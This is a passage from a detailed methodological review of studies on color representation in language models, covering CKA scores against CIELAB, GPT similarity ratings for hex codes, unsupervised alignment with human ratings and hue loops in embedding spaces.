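- MLMC, a naming study with 8,521 mostly plain descriptions in ten languages, 4,677 of them English
- M-ColorNames, 21,364 more fanciful names in six languages, from the ColorNames website
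- 122 Munsell chips with measured CIELAB coordinates

Their main score was centered kernel alignment (CKA). Like RSA, it compares two tables of similarities, but it uses the values as well as their order. The first step converts each distance d into a similarity, exp(−d²/2σ²), where σ is the median distance in that space. Two items at the median distance have a similarity of 0.61. The second step centers each table, by subtracting the average of each row and column and adding back the overall average, so that a table in which everything is equally similar becomes all zeros. The last step multiplies the two tables entry by entry, adds up the products and divides by the size of each table:

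CKA(K, L) = Σᵢⱼ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / (‖K‖ ‖L‖)

The score is 1 if the centered tables are proportional. Rotating either space or scaling it uniformly does not change the score. CKA also does not test whether the hues form a loop. In its simplest version, which uses dot products of the vectors as similarities, six hues on a straight line score 0.48 against six evenly spaced on a circle.

Loyola and colleagues found that the language models scored lower, with CKA with CIELAB mostly between 0 and 0.2 across layers and models. On the English descriptions and M-ColorNames, CKA peaked between layers 0 and 6, then fell by about 80% by the last layer. For the Munsell chips, the match seemed to be stronger and to last through more of the layers.

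Most of that advantage came from the small number of chips. When the researchers drew five random samples of 122 English descriptions from MLMC, the peaks rose to between 0.20 and 0.26, much closer to the Munsell scores. The scores still declined toward the last layer. The table gives these averages and a separate comparison between languages that uses the same score.

| Model | CIELAB: peak | CIELAB: layer of peak | CIELAB: last layer | Between languages: layer 0 | Between languages: last layer |
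|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.26 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.25 | 4.4 (average) | 0.17 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.24 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.24 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.66 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.20 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.62 | 0.29 |

Small samples raise the score because ordinary CKA does not start from zero. Each table includes every item's similarity to itself, which is high in both tables no matter what the items are. With few items and many dimensions, this guaranteed agreement makes up much of the total. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximation for the score of two sets of random vectors that have nothing to do with each other, again for the simplest version of CKA:

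chance score ≈ pq / √[(p² + (n + 1)p)(q² + (n + 1)q)]

Here n is the number of items, and p and q are the numbers of dimensions. For 2,000-dimensional vectors compared with the three dimensions of CIELAB, the formula gives about 0.01 with all 4,677 English descriptions but 0.15 with only 122. The true figure for language models should be lower, because their vectors vary mainly along a limited number of directions. Loyola and colleagues report that shuffled and random data scored near zero, but they give no figures by sample size.

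Even so, the score expected by chance in their results seems to change with sample size. In a separate test with up to 1,000 descriptions, last-layer scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.10. With 122 descriptions, every model's last-layer score was 0.05 to 0.07 higher. Some of the agreement that remains at the last layer in the small samples is therefore probably due to chance.

One remedy is the debiased version of CKA that Murphy and colleagues recommend, which stays near zero for unrelated data and can be negative. The other is the method of Gröger and colleagues, which re-pairs the items at random many times and counts only the part of the score above what the random pairings produce. This method can also correct for choosing the best layer after seeing the scores, since the highest of 30 or 40 scores will be high partly by luck. But luck is unlikely to explain where the peaks fell, because for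 four of the five models, all five samples peaked at the same layer.

### What a peak at layer 0 can show

At layer 0, the vector for a description is the average of its tokens' static vectors. Because the English descriptions in MLMC average about two words, many of them share a word, which alone makes their vectors similar.

Averaged word vectors can match CIELAB to some degree even if the model has learned nothing about color, as long as each word always has the same vector. Suppose the vectors for *dark*, *light*, *green* and *pink* were equal in length and at right angles to one another. The averaged vectors for "dark green" and "light green" would have a cosine similarity of 0.5, because half of each is the vector for *green*. The similarity would be 0.71 between "green" and "dark green", and 0 between "dark green" and "light pink". In CIELAB, two colors that people call some kind of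 green also tend to be closer than a green and a pink.

A peak at layer 0 shows that the words alone, without any processing of context, are enough to produce the match to CIELAB at that layer. The match could arise because the model places *green* near *teal*, which would be color geometry, or simply because descriptions that share a word have similar vectors. The peak cannot distinguish these explanations, and neither can a comparison with shuffled data. Shuffling pairs the descriptions with the wrong colors, so two descriptions that contain *green* no longer belong to similar colors, and the effect of shared words disappears along with any effect of color geometry.

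Several controls would help. One could compare only descriptions that have no token in common, or give every token a random vector and see how much of the score survives. A third possibility comes from research on image models. Igali and Shamoi (2026), in *Beyond Color Geometry*, wanted to know whether such models match human color categories beyond what distance in CIELAB explains, so they used a partial correlation:

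r(m, f | l) = (r_mf − r_ml r_fl) / √[(1 − r_ml²)(1 − r_fl²)]

The letters m, f and l stand for the tables of pairwise differences for the model, the human categories and CIELAB, respectively. Correcting for CIELAB lowered one model's correlation with the human categories from 0.44 to −0.03, but lowered another's only from 0.67 to 0.47. For text models, one could use CIELAB as f and a table of shared words as l.

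Shared words cannot explain all of the match between static vectors and CIELAB. The 18 terms used by Abdou and colleagues are different single words, and fastText still reached a τ of 0.23 with them. Static vectors therefore contain some real color geometry, but the size of the layer-0 peaks in the newer models doesn't reliably show how much.

Loyola and colleagues call the match with CIELAB "weak". Another reason for caution about that word is that no text model could score 1 when people use the same name for different shades. If two people type "green" for two different shades, a model gives both descriptions the same vector, but the shades have different CIELAB coordinates. A fairer maximum would be the score of an ideal listener who places each description at the average of the colors that people give that name.

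The researchers think similarity to CIELAB declines in later layers because these layers serve to predict the next word, and similarity between colors is of little use for that. Averaging the hidden states of the words in a description may add to the decline. Because the models are causal, *dark* has the same hidden state in "dark green" and "dark blue" at every layer. *Green* starts out the same in "dark green" and "light green" but changes with the word before it. In deeper layers, the average may therefore group descriptions more by their first word and less by their hue.

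This can't be the whole explanation, because the scores also fell by a factor of two to four when the researchers used only the last token. That test also gave some odd results. Llama's peak rose from 0.21 to 0.24 and moved from layer 0 to layer 3, which suggests that context can improve the match when the color word comes last. But Mistral's peak fell from 0.22 to 0.04. Since that peak was at layer 0, before any computation, the fall more likely reflects how the program split or padded the text than what the model has learned about color. In *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations*, Singh and Chopra (2026) found peaks in early to middle layers for hex codes, which contain no color words to share.

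### Agreement between languages

Loyola and colleagues also asked whether a model arranges colors in the same way in different languages. They took colors with descriptions in two languages, made a table of similarities for each language, and computed CKA between the two tables. The six models' averages ranged from 0.56 to 0.71 at layer 0 and from 0.29 to 0.56 at the last layer. Gemma-2-9B dropped to 0.13 halfway through its layers and then rose to 0.47.

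They conclude from the contrast between these scores and the lower ones for CIELAB that text-only models learn a partly universal geometry of color language, but not the geometry of color perception. This contrast is weaker evidence than it appears, because the two comparisons have different chance levels. CIELAB has three dimensions, whereas the vectors for each language have thousands. If the vectors effectively use 100 dimensions and there are 200 colors, roughly the number of descriptions that MLMC has for several of its languages, the approximation from Murphy and colleagues gives a chance score of 0.07 against CIELAB and 0.33 between two languages. A score of 0.6 between languages and one of 0.2 with CIELAB could both be well above chance, but the difference between them wouldn't measure universality.

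Shared words are a problem here too. Related languages have many identical or similar color words, such as *orange* in English, French and German, and the researchers cite similar subword tokens as one reason for the early agreement. Comparing only languages written in different scripts would reduce this effect.

### Effective rank and color tasks

Loyola and colleagues point to effective rank to explain why some layers match CIELAB better than others. Effective rank measures how many directions the vectors spread along substantially. It is calculated from the singular values, which measure the spread along each direction, and is low when a few directions account for nearly all the spread. Across layers, effective rank correlated with the alignment scores at between 0.76 and almost 1, depending on the model and the dataset. The researchers interpret this as a sign that later layers compress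 the vectors and lose fine distinctions between colors.

The way CKA is calculated could partly explain a correlation that high. Uncorrected CKA has a higher chance level when the vectors spread over more directions. By the same approximation, with 122 items compared to CIELAB, the chance level rises from 0.04 for 10 dimensions to 0.10 for 100. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) shows that adding random noise to a model's vectors increased their uncorrected CKA score, although noise contains no information. Loyola and colleagues advise using their values only to compare layers, but those comparisons also need a correction if effective rank changes from layer to layer, because the chance level changes with it.

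The study's last test used linear probes on six practical tasks, such as telling bright colors from muted ones. In the best-known task, the probe sorted descriptions into warm and cool colors, where guessing would give about 50% accuracy. Mistral reached 96.7% at layer 6, Llama 95.0% at layer 4 and Qwen 90.8% at layer 2. Accuracy then fell toward the last layer.

The task counts hue angles from 330° through 0° to 90° as warm and those from 90° to 270° as cool. It leaves out the angles from 270° to 330°, where the purples join the blues to the reds. A probe can pass by learning to separate *red*, *orange* and *yellow* from *green* and *blue*, which is possible whether the hues form an open line or a loop. The task is therefore not the direct test of circular hue structure that the researchers describe.

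The paper also says that accuracy was highest exactly where alignment with CIELAB peaked, but its results for the English descriptions put the alignment peak at layer 0 for all three models, several layers before the accuracy peaks. Its most prominent result is a correlation of 0.70 between CKA and warm–cool accuracy in Llama, with a p-value of 0.035, which together imply a sample of only about nine layers. This is one of 120 correlations computed from four measures of geometry, five tasks and six pairings of a model with a dataset. Fifteen of them (12.5%) were significant, where about six would be expected by chance at the 5% level. The average absolute correlation was 0.38. A layer that matches CIELAB better may be somewhat more useful for color tasks, but these data do not establish it.

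## Colors given as number codes

Some of the clearest color circles in research on language models come from hex codes such as #9B081A, not from color words. The two inputs test different things, because a hex code gives the amounts of red, green and blue light in a color, and a model can work out from those numbers how similar two colors are. For a word such as *orange*, the model has only what it has learned from how people use the word.

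### The circle in the notation

Arithmetic on hex codes is enough to produce a hue circle. Each code can be treated as a point with three coordinates from 0 to 255. The six vivid screen colors, in order, are red (255, 0, 0), yellow (255, 255, 0), green (0, 255, 0), cyan (0, 255, 255), blue (0, 0, 255) and magenta (255, 0, 255). Each step around the loop changes one coordinate by 255, so neighbors are 255 apart. Colors two steps apart differ in two coordinates and are 255√2 ≈ 361 apart. Opposites differ in all three and are 255√3 ≈ 442 apart.

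The distance between two colors depends only on the number of steps between them, so this loop is ordered, closed, evenly spaced and rotation-invariant. In CIELAB, the same six colors are only ordered and closed. A model that could read base-sixteen numbers and subtract them would therefore produce a more regular circle than people do, without having learned how colors look or how people talk about them.

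Training text pairs many codes with names, so a model may also translate #FFA500 into *orange* and then use what it has learned about the word. A circle made from codes is evidence about color words only to the extent that the model does this, and most experiments can't show whether it does.

### Similarity ratings from GPT models

In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) converted the 14 wavelengths from Ekman's 1954 study into hex codes. They asked three OpenAI models (GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) to rate the similarity of every pair of colors on a scale from 0 to 1. Each model rated each pair ten times, and the researchers averaged the ratings.

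Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in the journal version of the same paper, report a correlation of 0.84 between GPT-4's ratings and those of Ekman's participants, and more than 0.6 for the other two models. The 2023 preprint gives 0.89 for color, with the same confidence interval as for loudness, so the 0.89 was probably a copying error. To fill in the color wheel, they interpolated between Ekman's colors to get 23, had GPT-4 rate all the pairs, and applied multidimensional scaling. The colors formed the familiar circle. The correlation applies only to Ekman's original 14 colors, because his participants never rated the added ones.

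The researchers regard such results as a lower bound on how much perceptual information text contains. That argument is weaker for color because the code already supplies three measurements of the stimulus. The prompt also contained three worked examples with human ratings. The last column below gives the straight-line distance between the colors in RGB, calculated from the codes.

| First color | Second color | Human similarity rating | RGB distance |
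|---|---|---|---|
| #ff5700 | #ff9b00 | 0.76 | 68 |
| #b3ff00 | #00ff61 | 0.45 | 204 |
| #FF0000 | #00b2ff | 0.02 | 402 |

The formula 0.91 − 0.0022 × distance reproduces all three ratings to within about 0.01. A model could therefore have inferred a usable rule from the prompt, though there is no evidence that GPT-4 did. GPT-4 could also have memorized Ekman's ratings, which textbooks and software packages reprint. Memorization can't explain its results in general, because GPT-4 reached 0.92 for musical pitch on new ratings that could not have been in its training data.

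To find out whether GPT-4 needed the codes, Marjieh and colleagues replaced them with other descriptions of the same 14 colors:

| What GPT-4 received | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| hex codes | 0.84 |
| color names | 0.79 |
| images of the two colors | 0.77 |
| words that people associate with each color | 0.53 |

They conclude that calculations on the codes may help a little but are not necessary. The result for color names supports this less firmly than it seems. The names were the closest matches from an online converter and included "guppie green", "bitter lime" and "vivid gamboge". Such names probably appear mostly in lists that give their codes, so GPT-4 may have been able to recover the code from the name. The word associations, which 17 people supplied while looking at patches of color, are harder to convert back into numbers. The figure of 0.53 for these associations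 is therefore better evidence of what the use of words can contribute, and it is well below 0.84.

### Naming the same codes in English and Russian

The researchers also had the models name colors, a task that arithmetic alone can't solve. They gave each model the hex codes of the 330 Munsell chips and a list of 15 color names, once in English and once in Russian. For comparison, 103 English speakers and 51 Russian speakers chose names from the same lists for colored squares.

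They compared the resulting maps with the adjusted Rand index, which measures how often two maps agree on whether a pair of chips shares a name. It is about 0 for random groupings and 1 for identical ones. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and GPT-3 scored 0.59, 0.50 and 0.39 in English, and 0.54, 0.50 and 0.35 in Russian. Two earlier laboratory studies of human naming scored 0.73 and 0.75 against the same English data, so GPT-4 matched that data less closely than other people did. In English, GPT-4 used *turquoise* as the main name for 46 chips, while the human participants used it for 15.

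Russian has separate basic words for dark blue (*siniy*) and light blue (*goluboy*), and GPT-4 distinguished between them. In GPT-4's map, *siniy* was the main name for 18 chips and *goluboy* for 33. In the human map, the counts were 29 and 26. GPT-3.5 also made the distinction. Since the color codes were the same in both languages, the difference in naming must come from what the models had learned about the words. Marjieh and colleagues leave open whether the language changes how a model represents the colors or only where it draws the boundaries between names.

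In a further control, GPT-4 was given the colors as CIELAB coordinates instead of hex codes. Its similarity ratings still predicted the human ones and still formed a wheel, but its naming got worse. The researchers attribute the worse naming to training data, since hex codes are common on web pages. The result also fits the idea that a model can judge similarity from any sensible set of coordinates, but can name colors only if it was trained on texts that connect those particular numbers with words.

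### Matching colors without their labels

To correlate two sets of ratings, a researcher must know which color in one set corresponds to which in the other. Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2024), in *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*, instead asked whether the pattern of similarities alone was enough to identify the colors.

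Their human data came from 426 people with typical color vision (color-neurotypical) and 257 with red-green color blindness (color-atypical). Participants rated pairs from a set of 93 colors on a scale from 0 (very similar) to 7 (very different). GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rated all the pairs from hex codes on the same scale, five times each. Unlike the earlier prompt, this one contained no human ratings as examples.

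Suppose that people's dissimilarities, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, are 0.3 for red and orange, 0.9 for red and blue, and 1.0 for orange and blue. In a model's table, the researcher has replaced the names of the three colors with A, B and C. The dissimilarity is 1.0 for A and B, 0.9 for A and C, and 0.3 for B and C. The only exact match is A as blue, B as orange and C as red. Swapping red and orange gives a total squared error of 0.02, since the two are at nearly the same distance from blue, while swapping red and blue gives 0.98.

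With 93 colors there are about 10¹⁴⁴ possible pairings, far too many to try. The method that Kawakita and colleagues used, Gromov–Wasserstein optimal transport, makes the search manageable by letting each color divide its match among several partners. The shares form a table Γ, in which Γᵢₖ is the share of the match between human color i and model color k. The computer then looks for the table that minimizes

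Σ (Dᵢⱼ − D′ₖₗ)² Γᵢₖ Γⱼₗ

where D is the human table of dissimilarities, D′ is the model's, and the sum runs over all i, j, k and l. If i matches k and j matches l, the distance between i and j should equal the distance between k and l, and the formula penalizes any difference.

An extra term, −εH(Γ), makes the calculation easier by rewarding tables that spread the shares more evenly, and ε sets its weight. Because the search can settle on a solution that is only the best in its neighborhood, the researchers ran it 500 times, each with a different ε and a random starting table. They kept the solution with the lowest mismatch, leaving out the extra term, and only then looked at the labels. A color counted as matched if its largest share went to the same color in the other table, which would happen by chance for 1 color in 93, or 1.08%.

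| Compared with color-neurotypical people | Rank correlation | Matching rate | Colors matched (of 93) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% | 85 |
| CIELAB | 0.71 | 4.3% | 4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% | 11 |
| RGB | 0.60 | 5.4% | 5 |
| color-atypical people | 0.57 | 7.5% | 7 |

GPT-4 and CIELAB differ by only 0.06 in correlation but by 81 in the number of colors matched. A perfectly even circle has no single best rotation, so it could have produced GPT-4's high matching rate only by luck. GPT-4's ratings must therefore share many of the irregularities in people's ratings.

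The low rates are harder to interpret because a near miss counts the same as a complete miss. If every color matched its neighbor on the circle, the rate would be 0% even though the two arrangements were almost the same. Something like this happened with GPT-3.5, whose colors mostly matched similar colors. The rates of 91.4% and 11.8% therefore don't mean that GPT-4's ratings are eight times as close to human ratings as GPT-3.5's.

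CIELAB failed more thoroughly, because its colors did not even match similar ones. Kawakita and colleagues conclude that color-space models do not adequately capture human similarity and that GPT-4 was not simply reproducing such a model. The second conclusion follows for plain distances in RGB and CIELAB. But GPT-4 also had an advantage unrelated to color, because it answered on the same scale as the participants, with a maximum of 7, while CIELAB differences have no such ceiling. The matching method uses the size of each difference, so a ceiling in only one table can worsen the fit. A rank correlation is much less sensitive to this. Compressing large CIELAB differences before the alignment would show how much of the gap comes from the scale.

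### Whether images explain GPT-4's advantage

Marjieh and colleagues argue that images don't explain the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, even though GPT-4 learned from images as well as text and GPT-3.5 did not. If images had been responsible, GPT-4 should have improved most on color. Its correlation with human ratings was 0.15 above the average of the other two models for color, but the gains were similar for pitch (0.16), taste (0.16) and consonants (0.14). Images are unlikely to teach a model much about how similar two musical notes sound, while better learning from text would explain all four gains.

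Both teams also showed GPT-4 the colors as images, but neither found that this helped. In one study, the correlation with Ekman's data was 0.77 for images and 0.84 for codes, although the image version had no worked examples and only one rating for each pair. In the study by Kawakita and colleagues, GPT-4 matched slightly fewer colors from images than from codes. These tests only vary the input GPT-4 gets when it answers, so they can't show what it learned from images during training and later applied to codes.

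The argument from equal gains is therefore the better one, but it compares models that differ in size, text and training method as well as in images. Settling the question would require two models that differ only in whether they learned from images. Until then, GPT-4's 91.4% is weak evidence about text-only learning. GPT-3.5's 11.8% is cleaner evidence, and although the score is low, it reflects a real correspondence, with 11 matches compared with the one expected by chance.

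All these results also concern the models' answers. A model can produce human-like ratings without arranging its hidden states in the same way, and OpenAI did not give researchers access to GPT-4's vectors.

### A circle that appears and weakens

Singh and Chopra studied four open-weight models (Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.2-3B, Gemma-7B and Qwen-3-4B). They gave each model the text "The description of the color given as" followed by a hex code, and recorded the hidden state of the last token at every layer. For each pair of colors, they computed the cosine dissimilarity between the hidden states, which is 0 when two vectors point in the same direction. They then used multidimensional scaling to turn each layer's dissimilarities into a two-dimensional map.

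The paper compares each layer with human similarity ratings in two ways. One is a rank correlation between the two tables of dissimilarities. The other is Procrustes analysis, which rotates or mirrors the model's map to fit the human one as closely as possible and measures the remaining error. The ratings come from the collection assembled by Marjieh and colleagues, which takes its color data from Ekman. The paper does not explain how the codes correspond to Ekman's lights, and its printed examples include muted colors that are not in the spectrum, such as #73B7C3, a grayish light blue.

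In the early layers, some similar colors lay together in fragments of the map. A circle close to the human one appeared in the early-middle layers and then lost its shape toward the output. Both scores rose and fell in the same way in the two Llama models and in Gemma. Qwen's scores recovered briefly in the deeper layers before falling again, which Singh and Chopra say they cannot yet explain. They publish the scores as curves without stating the values, so the location of the peak is clearer than the strength of the match.

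The researchers checked that a second mapping method, Isomap, gave similar pictures, and they resampled the colors 1,000 times to see whether a few of them produced the pattern. They did not compare the hidden states with plain RGB distances, so a circle in the hidden states could be the one already present in the codes. The models can read the notation. Continuations of the prompt for #9B081A included "60% red, 3% green, 10% blue", which is correct, along with "dark red" and "maroon". They also included a lightness of 12.7%, though the HSL value is about 32%. The text after a code draws on both amounts of light and color names, and the circle could come from either.

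Singh and Chopra say the circle comes from purely linguistic supervision, which is accurate only if web page code counts as language.

### Why codes and phrases peak at different layers

For color phrases such as "dark green", the match with CIELAB was often strongest at layer 0, whereas for number codes the match with human ratings developed over later layers.

| | Color phrases | Hex codes |
|---|---|---|
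| Study | Loyola and colleagues | Singh and Chopra |
| Vector | average over all tokens | last token |
| Reference | CIELAB | human similarity ratings |
| Score | centered kernel alignment | rank correlation and Procrustes fit |
| Strongest match | mostly layers 0 to 6, often layer 0 | early-middle layers |

The most likely cause of the difference between color words and hex codes is the input itself. At layer 0, the static vector for *green* can already reflect what the model has learned about the word, but a piece of a hex code doesn't specify a color by itself, because FF means a lot of red in one position and a lot of blue in another. This explanation is inferred from how the models work, since no experiment has compared the two inputs under the same conditions.

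If a model splits codes into pairs of characters, red (#FF0000), yellow (#FFFF00) and green (#00FF00) all end in 00, so their last-token vectors are identical at layer 0. Averaging over the tokens gives red, green and blue (#0000FF) the same vector, because each consists of one FF and two 00s. Real models split codes in various ways, but as long as a code takes several tokens, the model has to combine them before it can represent the color. The circle therefore can't be complete at layer 0, whether the researcher uses the last-token vector or the average.

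The last-token method probably makes the early maps look more fragmented. Codes for vivid reds, oranges, yellows and yellow-greens tend to end in 00, and codes for vivid blues in FF. At layer 0 this would group the colors by their amount of blue, so similar colors would often be in the same group, but the colors would not form a loop.

For phrases, the choice of vector seems to matter less for where the peak falls. When Loyola and colleagues switched from the average to the last token, only Llama's peak moved. Qwen's stayed at layer 0, and its score rose from 0.19 to 0.23. English usually puts the hue last, as in "dark green", so the last token often contains the hue before any processing. (In Mistral and the two Gemma models the last-token scores were so low that the position of their peaks means little.)

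The later decline may occur for both inputs because the last layers help predict the next token. That token may be unrelated to hue after either a hex code or a phrase. For example, a hex code may be followed by a comma or the word "is" whatever the color. Two very different colors can then have similar vectors because the same words are likely to follow them.

A direct test would give one model the same colors as codes and as phrases, then score both against the same human ratings at every layer, using the average token vector and the last token's vector. If the explanation above is right, the match with the ratings should peak at a later layer for codes than for phrases, whichever vector is used. Scoring the codes against RGB distance too would show whether their circle follows human judgments where those differ from RGB distance, for instance on how far blue is from cyan.

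## The hue loop and the effects of lightness and saturation

A hue loop is more informative when it comes from color words than from number codes, because the arithmetic of the codes already contains one. In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) found a hue loop in the vectors that an OpenAI text-embedding model produced for color names. This kind of model turns a passage into a single vector, and passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. The researchers put each color name into the same short text, such as "The color of the object is teal. What color is the object?" Each resulting vector has 3,072 numbers and a length of 1.

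Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the vectors vary most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they vary most, and so on. Plotting the vectors along three of these directions gave a three-dimensional map. The color names lay roughly around a loop in the order red, purple, blue, green, yellow, orange and back to red, as on a color wheel.

### From a loop to distances along it

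The loop was bent and stretched, so Modell and colleagues asked how distances on it relate to distances between hues. Their theory treats a concept as a set of values with a distance between any two of them. For color, the values are hue angles, and the distance is the shorter way around the circle:

d(x, y) = min(|x − y|, 2π − |x − y|)

The theory makes two assumptions. One is continuous correspondence: every hue has its own direction in the model's space, and a small change of hue changes the direction only slightly. A circle of hues must then give a closed loop of vectors, however bent. The other assumption is that cosine similarity falls with distance. For hues closer together than some limit, it must depend only on the distance between them:

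cos(u, v) = g(d²), with g′(0) < 0

These assumptions lead to a theorem about path lengths. For vectors of length 1, g(0) = 1, so

‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2 cos(u, v) = 2[g(0) − g(d²)] ≈ −2g′(0) d²

For small steps, the straight-line distance between two vectors is therefore √(−2g′(0)) times the distance between their hues. Any route around the loop is a chain of small steps, and the error in the approximation vanishes as the steps shrink, so the same factor applies to the whole route:

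length along the loop = √(−2g′(0)) × length along the hue circle

The theorem is useful because a bent loop can bring two very different hues close together in a straight line, even though the path between them along the loop is long. If the theorem applies, distances along the loop are proportional to distances along the hue circle.

Modell and colleagues had only separate points, so they estimated the route with a nearest-neighbor graph. They linked each name to its K nearest neighbors, using the smallest K that kept every name connected, then measured the shortest paths through the links. Under isometry, these path lengths should be proportional to the hue distances. For the dates of the year, which also form a cycle, the corresponding correlation was 0.97. Modell and colleagues called isometry plausible for dates but only "weakly plausible" for colors.

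Their results for years show that an arrangement can have the right order but the wrong distances. In GPT-2, the years of the twentieth century lay along a curve in almost perfect order (Kendall correlation 0.97), but recent years were too far apart. The distances fitted well (0.99) only after the researchers replaced each year with log(2019 − year), where 2019 is the year GPT-2 was released. They made no such adjustment to the circle they used for color. If its angles were HSV hues, which seems likely, even a model with human-like spacing would fit it poorly, because equal steps in HSV hue look very unequal to people.

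A good fit would also not show that the loop is symmetric. If the hues lay at equal intervals along the edge of a long ellipse, distances along the edge would be exactly proportional to hue distances, and the correlation would be 1. But the two hues at the ends of the long axis would be farther apart in a straight line than the two at the ends of the short axis, so the arrangement would not be rotation-invariant. The test also depends on correct links, because one wrong link can create a shortcut across the loop. Modell and colleagues say that researchers often have to prune such links by hand.

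### How the choice of names shapes the loop

The names and their hex codes came from the XKCD survey, which produced a table of 954 colors. According to xkcd (2010), a name's RGB value is the point in RGB space where people chose that name most often. A broad name such as *green* can therefore have a vivid color, whereas the average of all the colors people called *green* would be grayer.

Modell and colleagues removed names with a saturation below 0.4 or a brightness above 0.8, names that did not obviously refer to a color, such as those of fruits and gemstones, and "some additional outliers". The table below applies the two numerical limits to six XKCD names, with hex codes from MetaCPAN, a library of Perl software. The other values follow from the codes.

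| Name | Hex code | HSV hue | HSV saturation | HSL lightness | Within the limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bright yellow green | #9DFF00 | 83° | 1.00 | 0.50 | yes |
| brownish green | #6A6E09 | 62° | 0.92 | 0.23 | yes |
| brown | #653700 | 33° | 1.00 | 0.20 | yes |
| brownish orange | #CB7723 | 30° | 0.83 | 0.47 | yes |
| brownish pink | #C27E79 | 4° | 0.38 | 0.62 | no |
| brownish grey | #86775F | 37° | 0.29 | 0.45 | no |

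(The paper does not define brightness. The table assumes HSL lightness, because a limit of 0.8 on HSV value would remove the most vivid yellows and oranges.)

Grays have no hue, so it makes sense to remove them from a test of hue, but doing so also changes the expected shape. All colors together fill a solid with the grays running through its middle. Removing the weakly saturated colors leaves a hole, so even a model that reproduced the whole solid would show a ring. The loop is therefore evidence that the model orders fairly saturated colors by hue. It can't show whether the grays would fall inside the loop, as they do in CIELAB, or somewhere else.

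The saturation and brightness limits use only the hex codes, so they could not have forced the model's vectors into hue order. Removing the outliers is more of a concern, because it would make the loop look cleaner than it was if the researchers chose them by looking at the map. The paper gives no rule for choosing them and doesn't report how many names were left.

The filter has no lower limit on brightness, so it keeps dark colors such as *brown*, unless *brown* was one of the outliers. *Brown* has a hue of 33°, almost the same as "brownish orange" and close to the web standard's *orange* at 39°. A model that puts *brown* far from *orange*, as people would, therefore gets a worse score, which could be one reason for the weak fit.

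Compound names raise the problem of shared words again, and here shared words can produce a whole loop. Suppose the vectors for *red*, *orange*, *yellow*, *green*, *blue* and *purple* are at right angles to one another. Suppose also that the vector for each of the six compounds of neighboring hues, from "red orange" to "purple red", is halfway between the vectors of its two words, rescaled to length 1. Each plain hue word is then 0.77 from the two compounds that contain it and 1.41 from every other plain hue word. Linking each name to its two nearest neighbors gives a closed ring of twelve equal steps in hue order. If the twelve hues are evenly spaced, the correlation in the path-length test is exactly 1.

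Even that ring would reflect how people name colors, since they combine neighboring hues and seldom say "red green". But it would not show whether the model places *red* nearer to *orange* than to *green*. A text-embedding model does more than average word vectors, so the effect on the real data is probably smaller. Repeating the test with one-word names would show how much of the loop depends on compounds.

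### Orange, brown, red, pink and gray

Measured colors show how far a faithful model should depart from a hue circle. Al-rasheed, Mohr and colleagues (2026), in *The stability of colour-emotion associations across colour presentation modes and experimental settings*, used paper samples that represent the best examples of the Arabic basic color categories. Five of them have these CIELAB values:

| Sample | L* | a* | b* | Chroma C* | Hue angle h |
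|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| orange | 57.7 | 49.0 | 56.7 | 74.9 | 49.1° |
| brown | 32.2 | 11.5 | 11.1 | 16.0 | 43.5° |
| red | 44.8 | 55.7 | 30.0 | 63.3 | 28.3° |
| pink | 70.7 | 34.6 | 13.4 | 37.1 | 21.2° |
| gray | 26.6 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.6 | undefined in practice |

The distance between two colors in CIELAB splits exactly into parts for lightness, chroma and hue:

ΔE² = ΔL² + ΔC² + ΔH², where ΔH = 2√(C₁C₂) sin(Δh/2)

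The hue part depends on chroma as well as on the angle between the hues. Near the gray axis, even a large angle makes little difference to the distance. Applied to the samples, the formula gives:

| Pair | Gap in hue angle | Full distance ΔE | Share of ΔE² due to hue |
|---|---|---|---|
| orange and brown | 5.6° | 64 | 0.3% |
| red and pink | 7.2° | 37 | 3% |
| red and orange | 20.8° | 30 | 67% |
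| brown and gray | undefined in practice | 17 | about 3% |

On a pure hue circle, brown would be orange's closest neighbor. In CIELAB, this brown is more than twice as far from orange as red is, and its nearest neighbor among the other four samples is gray. Among the four samples with a clear hue, the two closest in hue angle are the farthest apart in CIELAB.

The gray sample shows why we can't place grays on the hue circle. Al-rasheed and colleagues list its hue angle as 355°, but the average a* and b* values in the same table give about 311°. Neither figure is meaningful, because when chroma is below 1, tiny differences between measurements can change the angle greatly.

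Brown and pink have similar positions in other sets of best examples, though the exact distances differ. In *Feeling Blue or Seeing Red?*, a study of French color terms, brown and orange are 2.5 steps apart on Munsell's 100-step hue circle, but brown has half the lightness and chroma of orange. Pink is lighter than red, has lower chroma, and lies 7.5 steps toward purple, so "light red" describes it only roughly. The gray in that study is much lighter than the brown, so the two would be farther apart than the 17 units given above.

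Researchers sometimes avoid the difficulty by leaving brown out. *Word-color association from large-scale online data* uses only the other ten basic colors because brown belongs to both the chromatic and the achromatic class. A comparison of language models with people should include brown, since a model that places *brown* well away from *orange* has captured a real difference between the colors.

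In 2025, Modell proposed that color forms a circle. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) instead describes color as a cylinder (a hue circle with two further dimensions) or a cube, but doesn't test either shape on a model's color vectors. In the cylinder, every point has a hue angle, even at zero saturation. In the cube, as in RGB, the grays form a single line through the middle, so there is no hole. A test must therefore include grays to distinguish the two shapes.

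### Hex codes on a paraboloid

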